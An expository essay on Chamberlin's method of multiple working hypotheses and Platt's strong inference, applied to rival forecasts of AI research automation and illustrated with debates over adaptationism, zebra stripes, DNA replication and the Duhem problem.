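# Multiple Working Hypotheses and Strong Inference for Rival AI Scenarios

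## What did Chamberlin and Platt propose?

Multiple working hypotheses and strong inference are related methods for choosing between explanations when more than one fits the facts. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin urged investigators to develop every tenable explanation of a phenomenon side by side, so that none becomes a favourite. The biophysicist John Platt built on his work in *Strong Inference* (1964), describing a cycle in which investigators state the alternatives, run a test that can exclude some of them, and repeat with those that remain. Both men wrote for natural scientists, but people who forecast the course of artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty, because coherent stories with quite different endings can each account for everything that has happened so far.

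In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, invited AI company staff, academics, officials and forecasters to a workshop on AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that the participants with strong views fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress towards systems far more capable than people in every domain. The other expected slower progress and a plateau, with AI still short of human performance in at least some key areas. AI companies were already using their best models to help build the next ones, but this did not settle the disagreement. Some observers saw it as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others saw a better programming tool, comparable to the move from machine code to modern languages.

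Evidence that seemed to count against one side did not settle the dispute either. The models of mid-2025 had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, which someone who expected slow progress could take as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could answer that the models only lacked good software tools and would catch up once they had them. When AI could do a growing share of research tasks, someone who expected slow progress could reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so quick progress on them only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner. Neither reply is foolish, but both are available whatever happens. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may fail to decide between the clusters in advance, since each rests on assumptions that explain why events will later return to the expected course.

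### Chamberlin's family of hypotheses

Chamberlin was president of the University of Wisconsin when he read his paper to the Society of Western Naturalists in October 1889. The journal *Science* printed it the following February. In 1897 he shortened and altered it for geologists. *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (Raup and Chamberlin, 1995) reprints that later version with an introduction by the palaeontologist David Raup.

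Chamberlin distinguished three ways of working, the oldest of which was the method of the ruling theory. Someone explains a single case after a quick look. To be consistent, they then explain similar cases the same way, and soon they have a general theory with no more evidence than the first look supplied. In 1897 Chamberlin added the example of ancient physicists, who explained rising bodies by a principle of levity. He wrote that applying this principle a thousand times added no evidence that it was true, though it doubtless created the impression that it was. A forecaster who counts each new AI model as further confirmation of one scenario is in the same position if the rival scenario also allowed for that model.

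On Chamberlin's account, a theory gains power over a person through something like parental love. Once he has offered an original explanation that seems satisfactory, he grows fond of his "intellectual child". Without noticing, he then picks out and magnifies the facts that agree with it and neglects those that do not. He presses the theory to fit the facts and the facts to fit the theory. Calling the theory provisional is no protection, because he may hold it in a way that is "lovingly tentative" and still far from impartial. Chamberlin offered no data for any of this. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* (Betini, Avgar and Fryxell, 2017) recounts a study in which Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 lunar scientists before the first Moon landing and again over the following three and a half years, as the Apollo missions brought in results. The scientists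 whom colleagues had picked out as most attached to their theories did not change their views, even against overwhelming evidence. The study supports Chamberlin's account of the problem but does not show whether his remedy works.

Reformers before Chamberlin had tried to solve the problem by suppressing theory and just collecting facts. He thought this took the interest out of study, which came from the wish to know causes. He considered the second method, the single working hypothesis, a great advance. An investigator using this method treats the hypothesis as a means of finding facts, while the follower of a ruling theory looks for facts to support a conclusion. Chamberlin still distrusted the method because a working hypothesis can very easily turn into a ruling theory, and the investigator may never notice.

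Chamberlin's third method, the one he proposed, was to work with several hypotheses at once. The investigator considers every rational explanation of the phenomenon, including those that other people have proposed, and develops each as if it were his own. Chamberlin compares him to a parent, who must not fix his affections on one hypothesis and who knows that some will be rejected before they are fully developed. In the 1897 version, he writes that the method "divides the affections". He also concedes there that a day's fieldwork may have to follow the lines of inquiry that one hypothesis suggests, so the principle of equal treatment applies to the investigation as a whole rather than to each day's work.

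The method also leads people to look in more places, because each hypothesis suggests its own criteria and means of proof. Railsback (2004), in *T. C. Chamberlin's "Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses"*, a summary for modern students, gives the example of breccia, a rock made of broken fragments. Breccia can form when rocks grind along a fault, when a meteorite strikes, when the ground collapses, and in other ways. A geologist who thinks only of faulting finds the breccia beside a fault and stops looking. A geologist who has the other explanations in mind might also notice that the breccia lies in a circle along just one part of the fault, and that it comes with shatter cones, which point to an impact that happened beside the fault by coincidence. Railsback also includes "none of the above" in the list of hypotheses, which Chamberlin did not do so plainly.

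Chamberlin's main example was the origin of the Great Lakes basins, which geologists were then debating. One explanation was that the basins were old river valleys whose outlets had become blocked, and this was demonstrably part of the explanation. Another was that glaciers had dug them. There was good evidence for this too, since great lobes of ice had filled the basins and the debris on their leeward side held much material from the lake bottoms. A third was that the earth's crust had bent downward beneath them, which accounted for certain features that the other two did not readily explain. Chamberlin accepted all three but thought none was sufficient alone, and he was not sure that even the three together were enough. He thought the real problem was to work out how much each had contributed. A geologist with only one hypothesis would never reach that question, because he would stop once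 he had found a cause that worked.

Chamberlin admitted that the method has several drawbacks. A person can put only one line of thought into words at a time, so someone who thinks along several at once finds it hard to explain himself and tends to fall silent. (Railsback suggests keeping the list of hypotheses on paper.) Beginners also dislike the method, because they would much rather hear that glaciers scooped out the Great Lakes than estimate how much each of three agencies contributed. A more serious worry, about practical affairs, appears only in the 1890 version. A mind that responds to every small piece of evidence may waver endlessly, and Chamberlin compared it to a chemist's balance that is too delicate for weighing coarse goods. He granted that sticking to a poorer policy can work better than vacillating between better ones.

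Others have doubted that anyone could be objective enough to follow the method. Raup reports this view in the introduction to Raup and Chamberlin and quotes the petrologist A. F. Buddington: "No progress without prejudice!" The objection has some merit, because a person who has staked a reputation on one explanation will often look harder for evidence than a person considering five. That is a reason for a field to have some partisans, but it doesn't show that they are the best judges of the evidence they find.

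### Platt's tree

Platt wanted to explain why some sciences move so much faster than others. He thought the usual answers (easier subjects, cleverer people, bigger grants) were important but inadequate, and that the main factor was a habit of reasoning that scientists in the fast fields taught and practised systematically. He called this habit strong inference.

Step 1 is to devise alternative hypotheses. Step 2 is to devise a crucial experiment, or several, whose possible outcomes will each, "as nearly as possible", exclude one or more of the hypotheses. Step 3 is to carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result. Platt numbered the last step 1′ because it returns to the start. The investigator divides the surviving hypotheses into finer ones and repeats the procedure. Platt compared the process to climbing a tree and choosing a branch at each fork by the result of an experiment. First-year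 chemistry students follow a ready-made tree of this kind when they identify an unknown sample. They add one reagent, then choose the next by the colour of what forms. Researchers have to devise the forks themselves, and devising good ones is most of their work.

Platt's favourite examples came from molecular biology. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA is a double helix, which raised the question of whether its two strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested this. According to *Understanding biochemistry*, a 2019 primer, they grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, so that the DNA was heavy, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen, so that any new DNA would be light. They then separated the DNA in an ultracentrifuge, which sorts molecules by density. If the old strands stayed together, one round of copying would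 leave some helices wholly heavy and others wholly light. If the strands separated, every helix would have one old strand and one new one, and its density would be in between. Meselson and Stahl found the in-between density, which ruled out the idea that the strands stay together.

Platt's other examples are briefer. Seymour Benzer asked whether the genetic map is a simple line or has loops and branches, and the results of hundreds of fine-grained experiments fitted only the line. Alexander Rich asked whether the DNA helix always has two strands or can have three, and found that it can have either, depending on the ion concentration. This case is less tidy than Platt's scheme suggests, because Rich excluded the claim that there are always two strands but found that both structures are possible under different conditions.

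Platt also described this habit in daily use on the blackboards of Crick and Sydney Brenner at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. The top line would commonly show a new result, with two or three alternative explanations beneath it, or a list of what the experimenter might have done wrong. Further down were experiments that could shorten the list, and colleagues dropped in through the day to argue and amend. The number of alternatives could be small. At a conference in 1958, the physicist Leo Szilard told biologists that there were only about five possible ways for cells to make proteins, and that a few experiments would distinguish them.

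Platt recommended a private test he called The Question. Someone who hears a theory should ask, "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?", and someone who hears about an experiment should ask which hypothesis it disproves. He illustrated the need for this test with a story that he admitted might be apocryphal. A chemistry professor explains to his class why a certain chemical bond is longer in one compound than in another. When a student points out that the table shows it is shorter, the professor says that this is still easy to understand, and explains that instead. Platt wrote that a theory that can explain either result predicts nothing. The replies about mice and keyboards at the 2025 workshop resembled the professor's, though they were more careful.

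Platt suspected that many scientists avoided disproof because, when each holds a single hypothesis, disproving one means that its holder loses. Chamberlin's method makes disproof easier to accept by having each scientist hold several hypotheses, so that the contest is between ideas and nobody has to defend a favorite.

Platt gave weak evidence for his larger claim that the method explains why some fields advance much faster than others. He picked fields that had succeeded and found the method in them. He conceded that crucial experiments can be found in every field, but he did not measure how systematically researchers in the slower fields reasoned. Later critics attacked both his history and his philosophy of science. The Question is still useful, because its usefulness does not depend on whether it made molecular biology advance quickly.

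### From the laboratory to the forecast

The two methods fit together less smoothly than Platt implied. Chamberlin's hypotheses may all be true at once, in which case the investigator has to estimate how much each cause contributed. In the Great Lakes case three of them were true, so an investigator who ruled out river valleys after proving glacial digging would have made a mistake. Platt wanted mutually exclusive hypotheses, so that establishing one would rule out its rivals. Tests of such hypotheses seem to be uncommon in ecology and evolution. Betini and colleagues sampled 100 papers from five leading journals, and by their detailed breakdown 22 of these evaluated more than one hypothesis (their abstract gives 21). Only four of the 100 tested mutually exclusive hypotheses.

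AI forecasts have both kinds of rivalry in them, and it is easy to confuse the two. Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which AI research automation might go:

- AI systems do a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and capabilities explode.
- AI systems do a growing share of the research, but the scientific returns are too small to keep the process going, and it fizzles.
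- Some activities resist automation and hold back the whole, as a slow component limits a computer however fast the rest of it runs.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain central even if progress is rapid.

An explosion and an early fizzle cannot both be the outcome, but stubborn bottlenecks and new human work could easily operate together. Either could also slow a process that later explodes. Toner and colleagues describe these dynamics as Chamberlin would, saying that they might be at work to different degrees.

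A scenario describes how events could unfold over time, with or without a stated probability. A scenario family is the set of all scenarios that share one causal mechanism. Two scenarios of runaway self-improvement, one set in California in 2028 and the other in China in 2033, belong to the same family, and the failure of the first to occur on its date would not rule out the family. Comparing families therefore matters more than comparing individual scenarios, including those that commentators often contrast, such as AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology*.

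A signpost is an observation, with a threshold and a date, that a forecaster checks to learn which scenario family events are following. The idea is at least as old as Francis Bacon, whom Platt regarded as the founder of his method. Bacon named his crucial experiments after the fingerposts that stand where roads part. Many AI indicators don't meet this definition. For example, Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how often human staff review or step in on the research tasks they hand to AI systems. This is a sensible indicator, but it becomes a signpost only when someone writes down what level, by what date, would favour one family over another.

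Chamberlin recommended something similar to writing rival scenarios. He thought his method suited practical affairs as well as science, and advised anyone starting an enterprise to have in mind "hypothetical forecasts of the various contingencies", so that they would recognise whichever one arrived and be ready to act on it.

A forecaster usually cannot carry out Platt's third step, which is to run the crucial experiment. One group of physicists in Platt's essay thought of an experiment over supper, rearranged their apparatus by midnight and had the answer at four in the morning. Nobody can test the next five years of AI that way. Researchers can run trials on parts of the question, such as whether AI tools make programmers faster, but they cannot rerun the same years with a different bottleneck. The forecaster has to state the alternatives, choose the observations and then wait. This is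 closer to geology than to molecular biology, and Betini and colleagues point out that Chamberlin, as a geologist, devised his method with observational data in mind.

Waiting also carries a risk, because the most informative observation may come too late to be useful. The hardest parts of AI research to automate are probably choosing directions and leading whole research programmes, and Toner and colleagues warn that little evidence of progress on these may appear until shortly before automation is complete. As a partial solution, they suggest tracking how quickly AI systems advance through the easier kinds of work, from engineering to running experiments to proposing them.

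## How did biologists test single adaptive stories against rivals?

Like AI forecasters, evolutionary biologists cannot rerun the events they study. They observe a trait and must work out how it came about. Often they offer an adaptive story, an account of how natural selection shaped the trait for some function. Critics call this a just-so story when people accept it because it is plausible, without testing it against rivals.

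Gould and Lewontin (1979) made the best-known attack on this habit in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They began with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where the central dome rests on rounded arches. Four tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, lie between the arches, and each holds a mosaic that fits it well. Any dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces, and the artists used what was there, but a visitor might suppose that the architect made the spaces to hold the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the same mistake by finding a use for a trait and taking it as the reason the trait evolved.

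### One adaptive story after another

Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive story failed, biologists looked for another and never considered that the body part might not be "for" anything. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells made the shell stronger, and later decided that they worked as sieves. They first explained horns and antlers as weapons against predators, and later as symbols of competition between males. Gould and Lewontin allowed that all the newer explanations might be right. But if no new function came to mind, a biologist could still assume that one existed, or blame the failure to find it on ignorance of how the animal lived.

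Gould and Lewontin's most detailed example concerned mountain bluebirds. In 1976 David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The returning males attacked the dummy and, less often, their own mates. Both kinds of attack declined over the three trials, and those on the females fell almost to zero. Barash argued that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, since afterwards he can be fairly confident that the young are his. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the male might simply have recognised the dummy from the earlier trials. Barash could easily have checked this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after laying, but he did not.

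Eugene Morton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species. The males inspected the dummy but never attacked their mates, at any stage of nesting. Morton's team suggested that replacement females might be scarce among eastern bluebirds and plentiful in Barash's species, so that only Barash's males could risk driving off a suspect mate. They added that both results agreed with evolutionary theory, as they presumed the results of any careful study would. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory was if no careful study could contradict it. The same problem arose with Platt's chemistry professor, who could explain a bond whether it was long or short.

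Gould and Lewontin did not deny that selection was the most important mechanism of evolution. They wanted biologists to consider other explanations as well, and listed five alternatives to immediate adaptation:

- **Chance.** In a finite population, gene variants can spread or disappear by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. Even a helpful new mutation usually disappears. If its selective advantage is *s*, its chance of becoming established is only about 2*s*, so a mutation with a 1% advantage fails about 98 times in 100.
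- **A by-product of selection on something else.** *Tyrannosaurus* probably had tiny front legs because its head and hind legs had grown relatively larger, and growth in one part of a body affects the others.
- **Selection without adaptation, or adaptation without selection.** A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if food is so short that no more young survive. Conversely, many corals and sponges suit the local current because the current shapes them as they grow.
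- **Several equally good solutions.** *Cerion* land snails on windy Bahamian coasts develop white, thick, squat shells by 12 different combinations of growth pathways. Selection explains the shells, but history may be the only reason one island has one combination and another island a different one.
- **A later use for an existing part.** Spandrels belong here. So does the redness of blood, which would remain unexplained even if blushing turned out to help people attract mates.

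AI forecasters can make the same substitution. When a forecast date for runaway self-improvement passes, the forecaster can write a new scenario with a later date and a different trigger. The new scenario may be correct, but it belongs to the same scenario family, and the forecaster still has not considered whether the mechanism is wrong.

### Mayr's defence

The Harvard evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr agreed with much of this but rejected the conclusion. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), he argued that biologists should try adaptive explanations first. His reason was that almost any evolutionary change might have happened by chance, but probably nobody can ever prove that it did, whereas biologists can make selection a probable cause by showing that it would favour the trait. Mayr concluded that they should turn to chance only after every attempt to explain a trait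 by selection had failed, and then only tentatively.

Mayr saw nothing wrong with trying a second adaptive hypothesis when the first failed, since physicists and chemists do the same. Researchers studying how birds find their way had investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. He also thought that asking about function led to discoveries, as when William Harvey asked why veins have valves, which helped him discover the circulation of the blood. Without such questions, Mayr wrote, biologists would probably still not know what the thymus or the pituitary does.

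Mayr was right that a particular adaptive hypothesis can be tested, because it can fail. He gave the example of fleas, whose bristles seem to suit the hair of their hosts. If the match is an adaptation, unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of host should have evolved similar bristles. They often have, which is much better evidence than an explanation of one kind of flea's bristles.

His rule about order is harder to defend because it has no stopping point. Gould and Lewontin had already noted that people can always invent another adaptive story, so a biologist who must try them all first may never consider the alternatives. Showing that selection would favour a trait today also doesn't establish why the trait first appeared, as Gould and Lewontin argued with their example of the spandrels.

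Some non-adaptive explanations are easier to test than Mayr thought pure chance was. Among adults of the same species, larger animals tend to have larger brains, and the slope of this relationship usually lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Gould himself had once tried to explain this slope as an adaptation. Russell Lande then used breeding experiments on mice to show that selection on body size alone gives a slope of 0.35. This result matched what biologists would expect if brain size changed as a by-product of selection on body size. They had no reason to wait until every story about the advantages of brain size had failed before considering this explanation.

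Mayr replied that Gould and Lewontin's alternatives all ultimately rested on natural selection and were therefore legitimate forms of the adaptationist programme. This fairly describes by-products and later uses, but not Gould and Lewontin's first category, which they defined as no adaptation and no selection at all. Mayr did concede that nearly all evolutionists had underestimated chance, and that selection and chance usually act together.

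Godfrey-Smith (2001) argues in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* that people who debate adaptationism mix together three positions, each of which gives selection a central place in a different sense. Mayr's argument works best as advice about where to start. It cannot show how many traits selection has shaped, because a biologist who always looks for adaptive explanations first will end up with a lot of them.

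### Five explanations of zebra stripes

Biologists have tested several adaptive stories about zebra stripes together. Alfred Russel Wallace and Charles Darwin both discussed the stripes, and later writers added many more explanations. In *The function of zebra stripes*, Caro, Izzo and colleagues (2014) sorted the explanations into five groups and compared them in a single analysis.

Caro and colleagues compared striping across the wild members of the horse family. Three of the seven living species are zebras with bold stripes. The African wild ass has thin stripes on its legs, and the three Asiatic species have none. Striping also varies among the 20 subspecies in the analysis. If stripes evolved for a particular purpose, the most heavily striped animals should live where that purpose matters most. The researchers therefore measured how much each animal's range overlapped with conditions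 chosen to represent each hypothesis. For the social signal hypothesis, they used group size instead.

| Hypothesis | Where striping should be strongest | Result across subspecies |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage against trees | In woodland | No significant association |
| Confusing or evading predators | Where lions and spotted hyenas live | No significant association |
| Cooling | Where average maximum temperatures reach 25–30 °C | No significant association |
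| Social signals | In animals that form larger groups | No significant association |
| Deterring biting flies | Where tsetse flies live, or the climate suits horseflies for months at a time | Associated with striping on every part of the body examined |

These conditions tend to occur together. Spotted hyenas live in the hot tropics, for example, and tsetse flies rest on trees. A hypothesis tested alone could therefore look good only because the condition used to represent it was correlated with the real cause. Caro and colleagues put the factors into the same statistical models to see which best explained the stripes when the others were included. They also corrected for ancestry, since two related zebras may both have inherited stripes from a common ancestor and so count as less than two independent pieces of evidence.

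Among the subspecies, the number of months suited to horseflies predicted striping on the face, neck, flank, rump and legs, as well as the faint "shadow" stripes between the black ones. The p-values (the chance of an association at least this strong if no real one existed) ran from 0.006 for the legs to 0.05 for the neck. The range of tsetse flies predicted the number of belly stripes much more strongly, with a p-value of about 0.0000005.

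The comparison of whole species was less clear. Every species with body stripes overlapped more with tsetse flies, weather that suits horseflies, and lions than any species without them. Seven species were too few to separate the effect of flies from that of lions. Rump stripes were associated with spotted hyenas, and leg stripes were also associated with the range of a large predator. Comparing subspecies gave the analysis more statistical power, but the subspecies still belong to only seven species.

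The horsefly measure was also indirect. Nobody had counted horseflies across Africa and Asia, so Caro and colleagues counted consecutive months with temperatures between 15 and 30 °C and humidity between 30 and 85%. The number of months that best matched the stripes varied from six to nine, depending on the part of the body. That flexibility makes the weaker p-values less impressive, although the temperature threshold for the cooling hypothesis also varied, and temperature still did not predict striping.

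In *How the zebra got its stripes*, Larison, Harrigan and colleagues (2015) studied plains zebras across their African range and found that temperature was a particularly good predictor of striping. They thought this lent some support to the cooling hypothesis but said that more than one mechanism could explain it. Warmth also affects flies, so finding more stripes in warmer places does little to separate the cooling hypothesis from the fly hypothesis. Similarly, a rising benchmark score does little to help an AI forecaster choose between two scenarios if both predicted the rise.

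### Horses in striped coats

An experiment could test the cause more directly. Caro, Argueta and colleagues (2019), in *Benefits of zebra stripes*, watched horseflies around three captive plains zebras and nine horses at a livery yard in Somerset, England. The flies landed on zebras 0.26 times a minute and on horses 1.08 times a minute. They circled zebras and horses at rates that did not differ significantly, which suggested that stripes did not deter flies from approaching.

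Zebras and horses differ in much more than their stripes, including their smell and how they move. To test the effect of stripes alone, Caro and colleagues dressed seven horses in black, white and striped cloth coats, for half an hour each and in random order. Far fewer flies landed on the striped coats. Flies landed on the horses' bare heads at about the same rate whichever coat they wore, so the stripes evidently reduced landings on the cloth without making the whole horse less attractive to flies.

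Video showed that flies slowed down steadily before touching a horse but did not slow down in the last half-second before reaching a zebra, and often just bumped into it. The researchers saw no fly probe a zebra's skin for blood in 5.3 hours of watching, but saw this happen 239 times in 11 hours of watching horses. The zebras' behaviour probably accounts for some of that difference, as they flicked their tails about 112 times a minute, against 43 for the horses, and sometimes walked or ran away from flies.

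The experiment had some obvious weaknesses. The three coats were commercial products made of different fabrics, the people counting flies on them knew the hypotheses, and the flies were European. More importantly, the experiment did not test the rival explanations. It showed that stripes can stop flies landing, which must be true if stripes evolved for that purpose but could also be true if they evolved for another reason.

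The evidence against the rival explanations comes from other studies. *Benefits of zebra stripes* cites research showing that striped members of the horse family do not groom one another more than unstriped ones, which counts against a social function. Researchers have estimated that a lion can make out a plains zebra's stripes from at most about 80 metres by day and 11 metres at night. Beyond those distances the zebra looks grey, so plain grey hair would camouflage it just as well. Under the cooling hypothesis, black stripes heat up more than white ones, creating small air currents that help sweat evaporate. Experimenters covered barrels of water with striped hides and found no cooling. The hides were dry, so the experiment could not test evaporation, but later imaging of the air above hides did not find the currents.

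*Zebra stripes, tabanid biting flies and the aperture effect* (2020) describes one finding as "most damning" for the hypothesis that stripes confuse predators: across 40 African sites, lions kill more zebras than the zebras' numbers would predict. Ireland and Ruxton (2025), in *Zebra stripes*, reply that lions specialise in large prey. Lions also catch many zebras even though zebras accelerate quickly, but this doesn't show that the zebras' speed has nothing to do with lions. To judge whether stripes reduce kills, we would need to know how many zebras lions would kill if zebras had no stripes.

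### What remains disputed

When the 2014 study came out, Caro said in a statement from UC Davis that the debate could move on from why zebras have stripes to why flies avoid them. Eleven years later, Ireland and Ruxton thought it was too early to call the question settled. They used 19 questions to rate how well each hypothesis explained the details of the stripes. The biting-fly hypothesis had the best direct evidence, but they rated it a poor fit on six of the 19.

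Flies often attack the legs and belly, yet some zebras have weak stripes or none there. The upright mane has bold stripes although flies can't bite it. Mountain and Grevy's zebras live in drier places with fewer biting flies. Spots and checks also deter flies, so deterring flies does not explain why zebras have stripes in particular. *Cows painted with zebra-like striping can avoid biting fly attack* reports that earlier experiments found limits of about 5 centimetres for stripe width and 10 centimetres for spot diameter.

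The hardest question is why no other African grazer has stripes when so many live among the same flies. Caro and colleagues had suggested that zebras were especially vulnerable because flies could bite through their short hair and give them fatal diseases. Ireland and Ruxton answer that most of these diseases are serious in domestic horses but mild in zebras, or do not occur in Africa, or are too recent to have influenced the stripes. They add that zebras may have short hair because long hair would blur the stripes. How stripes deter flies is also still poorly understood, according to *Why don't horseflies land on zebras?* (2023), though its summary of the evidence favours the fly explanation over every rival.

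Ireland and Ruxton also want researchers to study their own hypothesis. They think the stripes may be a signal that helps wildebeest and other grazers find zebras and form mixed herds, in which each animal is safer from lions. On their scorecard, this hypothesis fits or possibly fits 18 of the 19 items. It fails only the item on supporting data, and they acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for it. They propose testing whether grazers approach real or dummy zebras more readily than they approach unstriped animals.

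Their scorecard is good for finding gaps in the fly hypothesis but poor for choosing its replacement, because someone who knows what zebras look like can adjust a story about signalling until it fits the mane, the rump and the tail. Gould and Lewontin's warning about plausible stories applies here. The fly hypothesis has more recorded failures partly because researchers have tested it much more. On present evidence it is still the best of the five explanations in the 2014 study. The experiments make it very likely that stripes reduce fly bites, but it is much less certain that this is the main reason zebras have stripes.

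### Answers that the question leaves out

All five of those explanations give the stripes a function. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues that asking "what is this trait for?" presupposes a function and so rules out other answers before any test. A biologist who suspects the trait is a by-product then seems to have given up, even if that explanation makes testable predictions. Asking why the trait has its present form and distribution allows both kinds of answer. Similarly, a forecaster who asks which bottleneck will slow AI down assumes that one will.

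In the zebra debate, biologists proposed by-product explanations only for parts of the pattern. Larison and colleagues found that leg stripes also varied with temperature, which was hard for the cooling hypothesis to explain because air currents should matter mainly on the back. They suggested that the legs might have stripes because leg and body stripes are genetically linked. Caro and Stankowich (2015), in *Concordance on zebra stripes*, proposed the reverse, that flies had favoured striped legs and the body stripes might have evolved as a result of that link, since more species have leg stripes than body stripes. If they are right, the most famous part of the pattern could be a by-product even though the fly hypothesis is true.

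These biologists came to compare rival explanations through their own disputes about adaptation, not by following Chamberlin's or Platt's advice. Gould and Lewontin cited neither man, nor did Mayr, and the paper on the 2019 zebra experiment and Ireland and Ruxton's review do not mention them. The practice is also far from routine in their field, since only about a fifth of the papers that Betini and colleagues sampled evaluated more than one hypothesis.

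In 2003, Thomas Kinraide and Ford Denison, writing for biology teachers, took the term "strong inference" from Platt and illustrated it with Pacific salmon, which return from the sea to breed in the streams where they hatched. The fish might find their way by sight or by smell. Experimenters covered the eyes of some salmon with black plastic discs, and the fish still got home. When they blocked the sense of smell with an anaesthetic ointment, most of the fish failed to return. The results counted against sight and supported smell, but Kinraide and Denison did not regard smell as proved. The ointment might have distressed the fish too much for them to navigate, or it might have dulled a third sense that nobody had listed as a possibility.

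## When does excluding hypotheses fail, and what can replace it?

Kinraide and Denison's doubts about the salmon experiment concerned a hidden assumption and an incomplete list of explanations. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem had raised both kinds of doubt as general objections to crucial experiments. Weber, in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, sets out the argument that Duhem attacked. In its simplest form it runs:

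1. Either hypothesis A or hypothesis B is true.
2. If A is true, the experiment will give a certain result. If B is true, it will not.
3. The experiment gives that result, so B is false.
4. Therefore A is true.

The logic is valid, so any error must come from the premises. Step 1 is false if the true explanation is neither A nor B. Step 2 is false if A and B can operate together, or if the predictions depend on another assumption that is false.

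### Causes that overlap

In 1983 the ecologists James Quinn and Arthur Dunham argued against applying this kind of reasoning rigidly in ecology, where several causes usually act at once. Suppose a farmer's barley is growing poorly and she wants to know whether it lacks water or nitrogen. She waters one plot, sees no improvement and rules out a lack of water. But if the soil lacks both, watering may not help until she adds nitrogen too, so she has excluded a real cause.

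*Adaptive inference for distinguishing credible from incredible patterns in nature* (2002) describes strong inference as working well in molecular biology, cell biology and physiology, where causes are single and separable and an experiment can give a yes-or-no answer. Ecologists often need to combine several kinds of tests to support one argument. The case for biting flies as the cause of zebra stripes, for example, rests on range maps, striped coats and video, none of which would be enough alone.

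Pigliucci (2002), in *Are ecology and evolutionary biology "soft" sciences?*, retells a story that shows how easily an interaction can go unnoticed. After the US National Institutes of Health refurbished a laboratory, mice that used to sleep for 35 minutes after an injection of hexobarbital woke up after 16. Investigators eventually traced the change to the red-cedar bedding in the new cages, which made the enzymes that break down the drug more active. They succeeded because few things in the laboratory could have changed, whereas an ecologist with the same puzzle in a forest would have far more possible causes to consider.

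The best reply is to treat each combination of causes as a separate hypothesis. The farmer can use four plots, giving one water, one nitrogen, one both and one neither. This is a factorial design. For problems with many possible causes, Dochtermann and Jenkins (2011), in *Developing multiple hypotheses in behavioural ecology*, recommend such designs, along with models that make quantitative predictions. "Water only", "nitrogen only" and "both" exclude one another, so Platt's method applies again. But the list grows quickly. Five possible causes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, even without considering how much each cause contributes.

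Pigliucci still offers strong inference as a possible remedy for slow progress in ecology, and asks for several hypotheses rather than two. That seems right where researchers can run experiments on field plots, but strong inference cannot help with a case like the Great Lakes, where Chamberlin accepted every cause on his list.

### Blaming an auxiliary assumption

A hypothesis rarely yields a prediction by itself. The investigator also needs auxiliary assumptions, for example about the instruments, and can blame one of those when the prediction fails. Duhem concluded that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. Philosophers often call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, but Ariew (1984) argues in *The Duhem Thesis* that Duhem's own thesis was different.

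Sober (2004) discusses two cases from astronomy in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*. Newton's theory, combined with the assumption that there were seven planets, gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and added an eighth planet, and astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit did not fit either, so Le Verrier and others considered another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. This time the assumed number of planets was correct, and Einstein showed that Newton's theory was wrong. Sober says that nothing in the orbits indicated which response would succeed.

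The problem affects even Platt's favourite experiment. Biologists in the mid-1950s had three hypotheses about how DNA copies itself. Watson and Crick proposed that the strands separate and each gains a new partner. Gunther Stent proposed that the old double helix stays whole and the copy is entirely new. Max Delbrück proposed that old and new material end up mixed together in pieces. After one round of copying, Meselson and Stahl found DNA of in-between density, which counted against Stent's hypothesis but fitted the other two. Delbrück's hypothesis implied that after a second round, the band of DNA in the centrifuge would shift towards the light end. Instead, the in-between band stayed where it was and a separate light band appeared.

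To exclude two of the three hypotheses, Meselson and Stahl had to assume that each band contained single double helices, because the centrifuge measured only density. If an old heavy helix had stuck end to end to a new light one, the pair would also have had the in-between density, and Stent could have been right. Weber notes that they could not yet test this. Their paper reported only how the old nitrogen was distributed and left open what the units in the bands were. They were also wrong about the length of the molecules, because their needles had broken the DNA into much shorter pieces, but luckily this did not affect density. About five years later, Meselson's student Ron Rolfe broke the DNA up further with sound waves and found that its density did not change, whereas it should have changed if heavy and light helices had been joined end to end.

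A determined supporter of Stent could have replied that chemical links between the helices resisted the sound waves. Someone could then test for the links, and the supporter could make another excuse. No experiment will ever count if every auxiliary assumption must first pass its own test.

Weber argues that scientists can ask which hypothesis explains the result without an extra mechanism, and do not need to refute the alternatives. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Strand separation, together with what Meselson and Stahl knew about their centrifuge, explained the bands. Stent's hypothesis needed something to hold the helices together, and nothing in it gave a reason to expect that. Nearly all biologists accepted the result at once, and Weber knows of only one exception, Delbrück.

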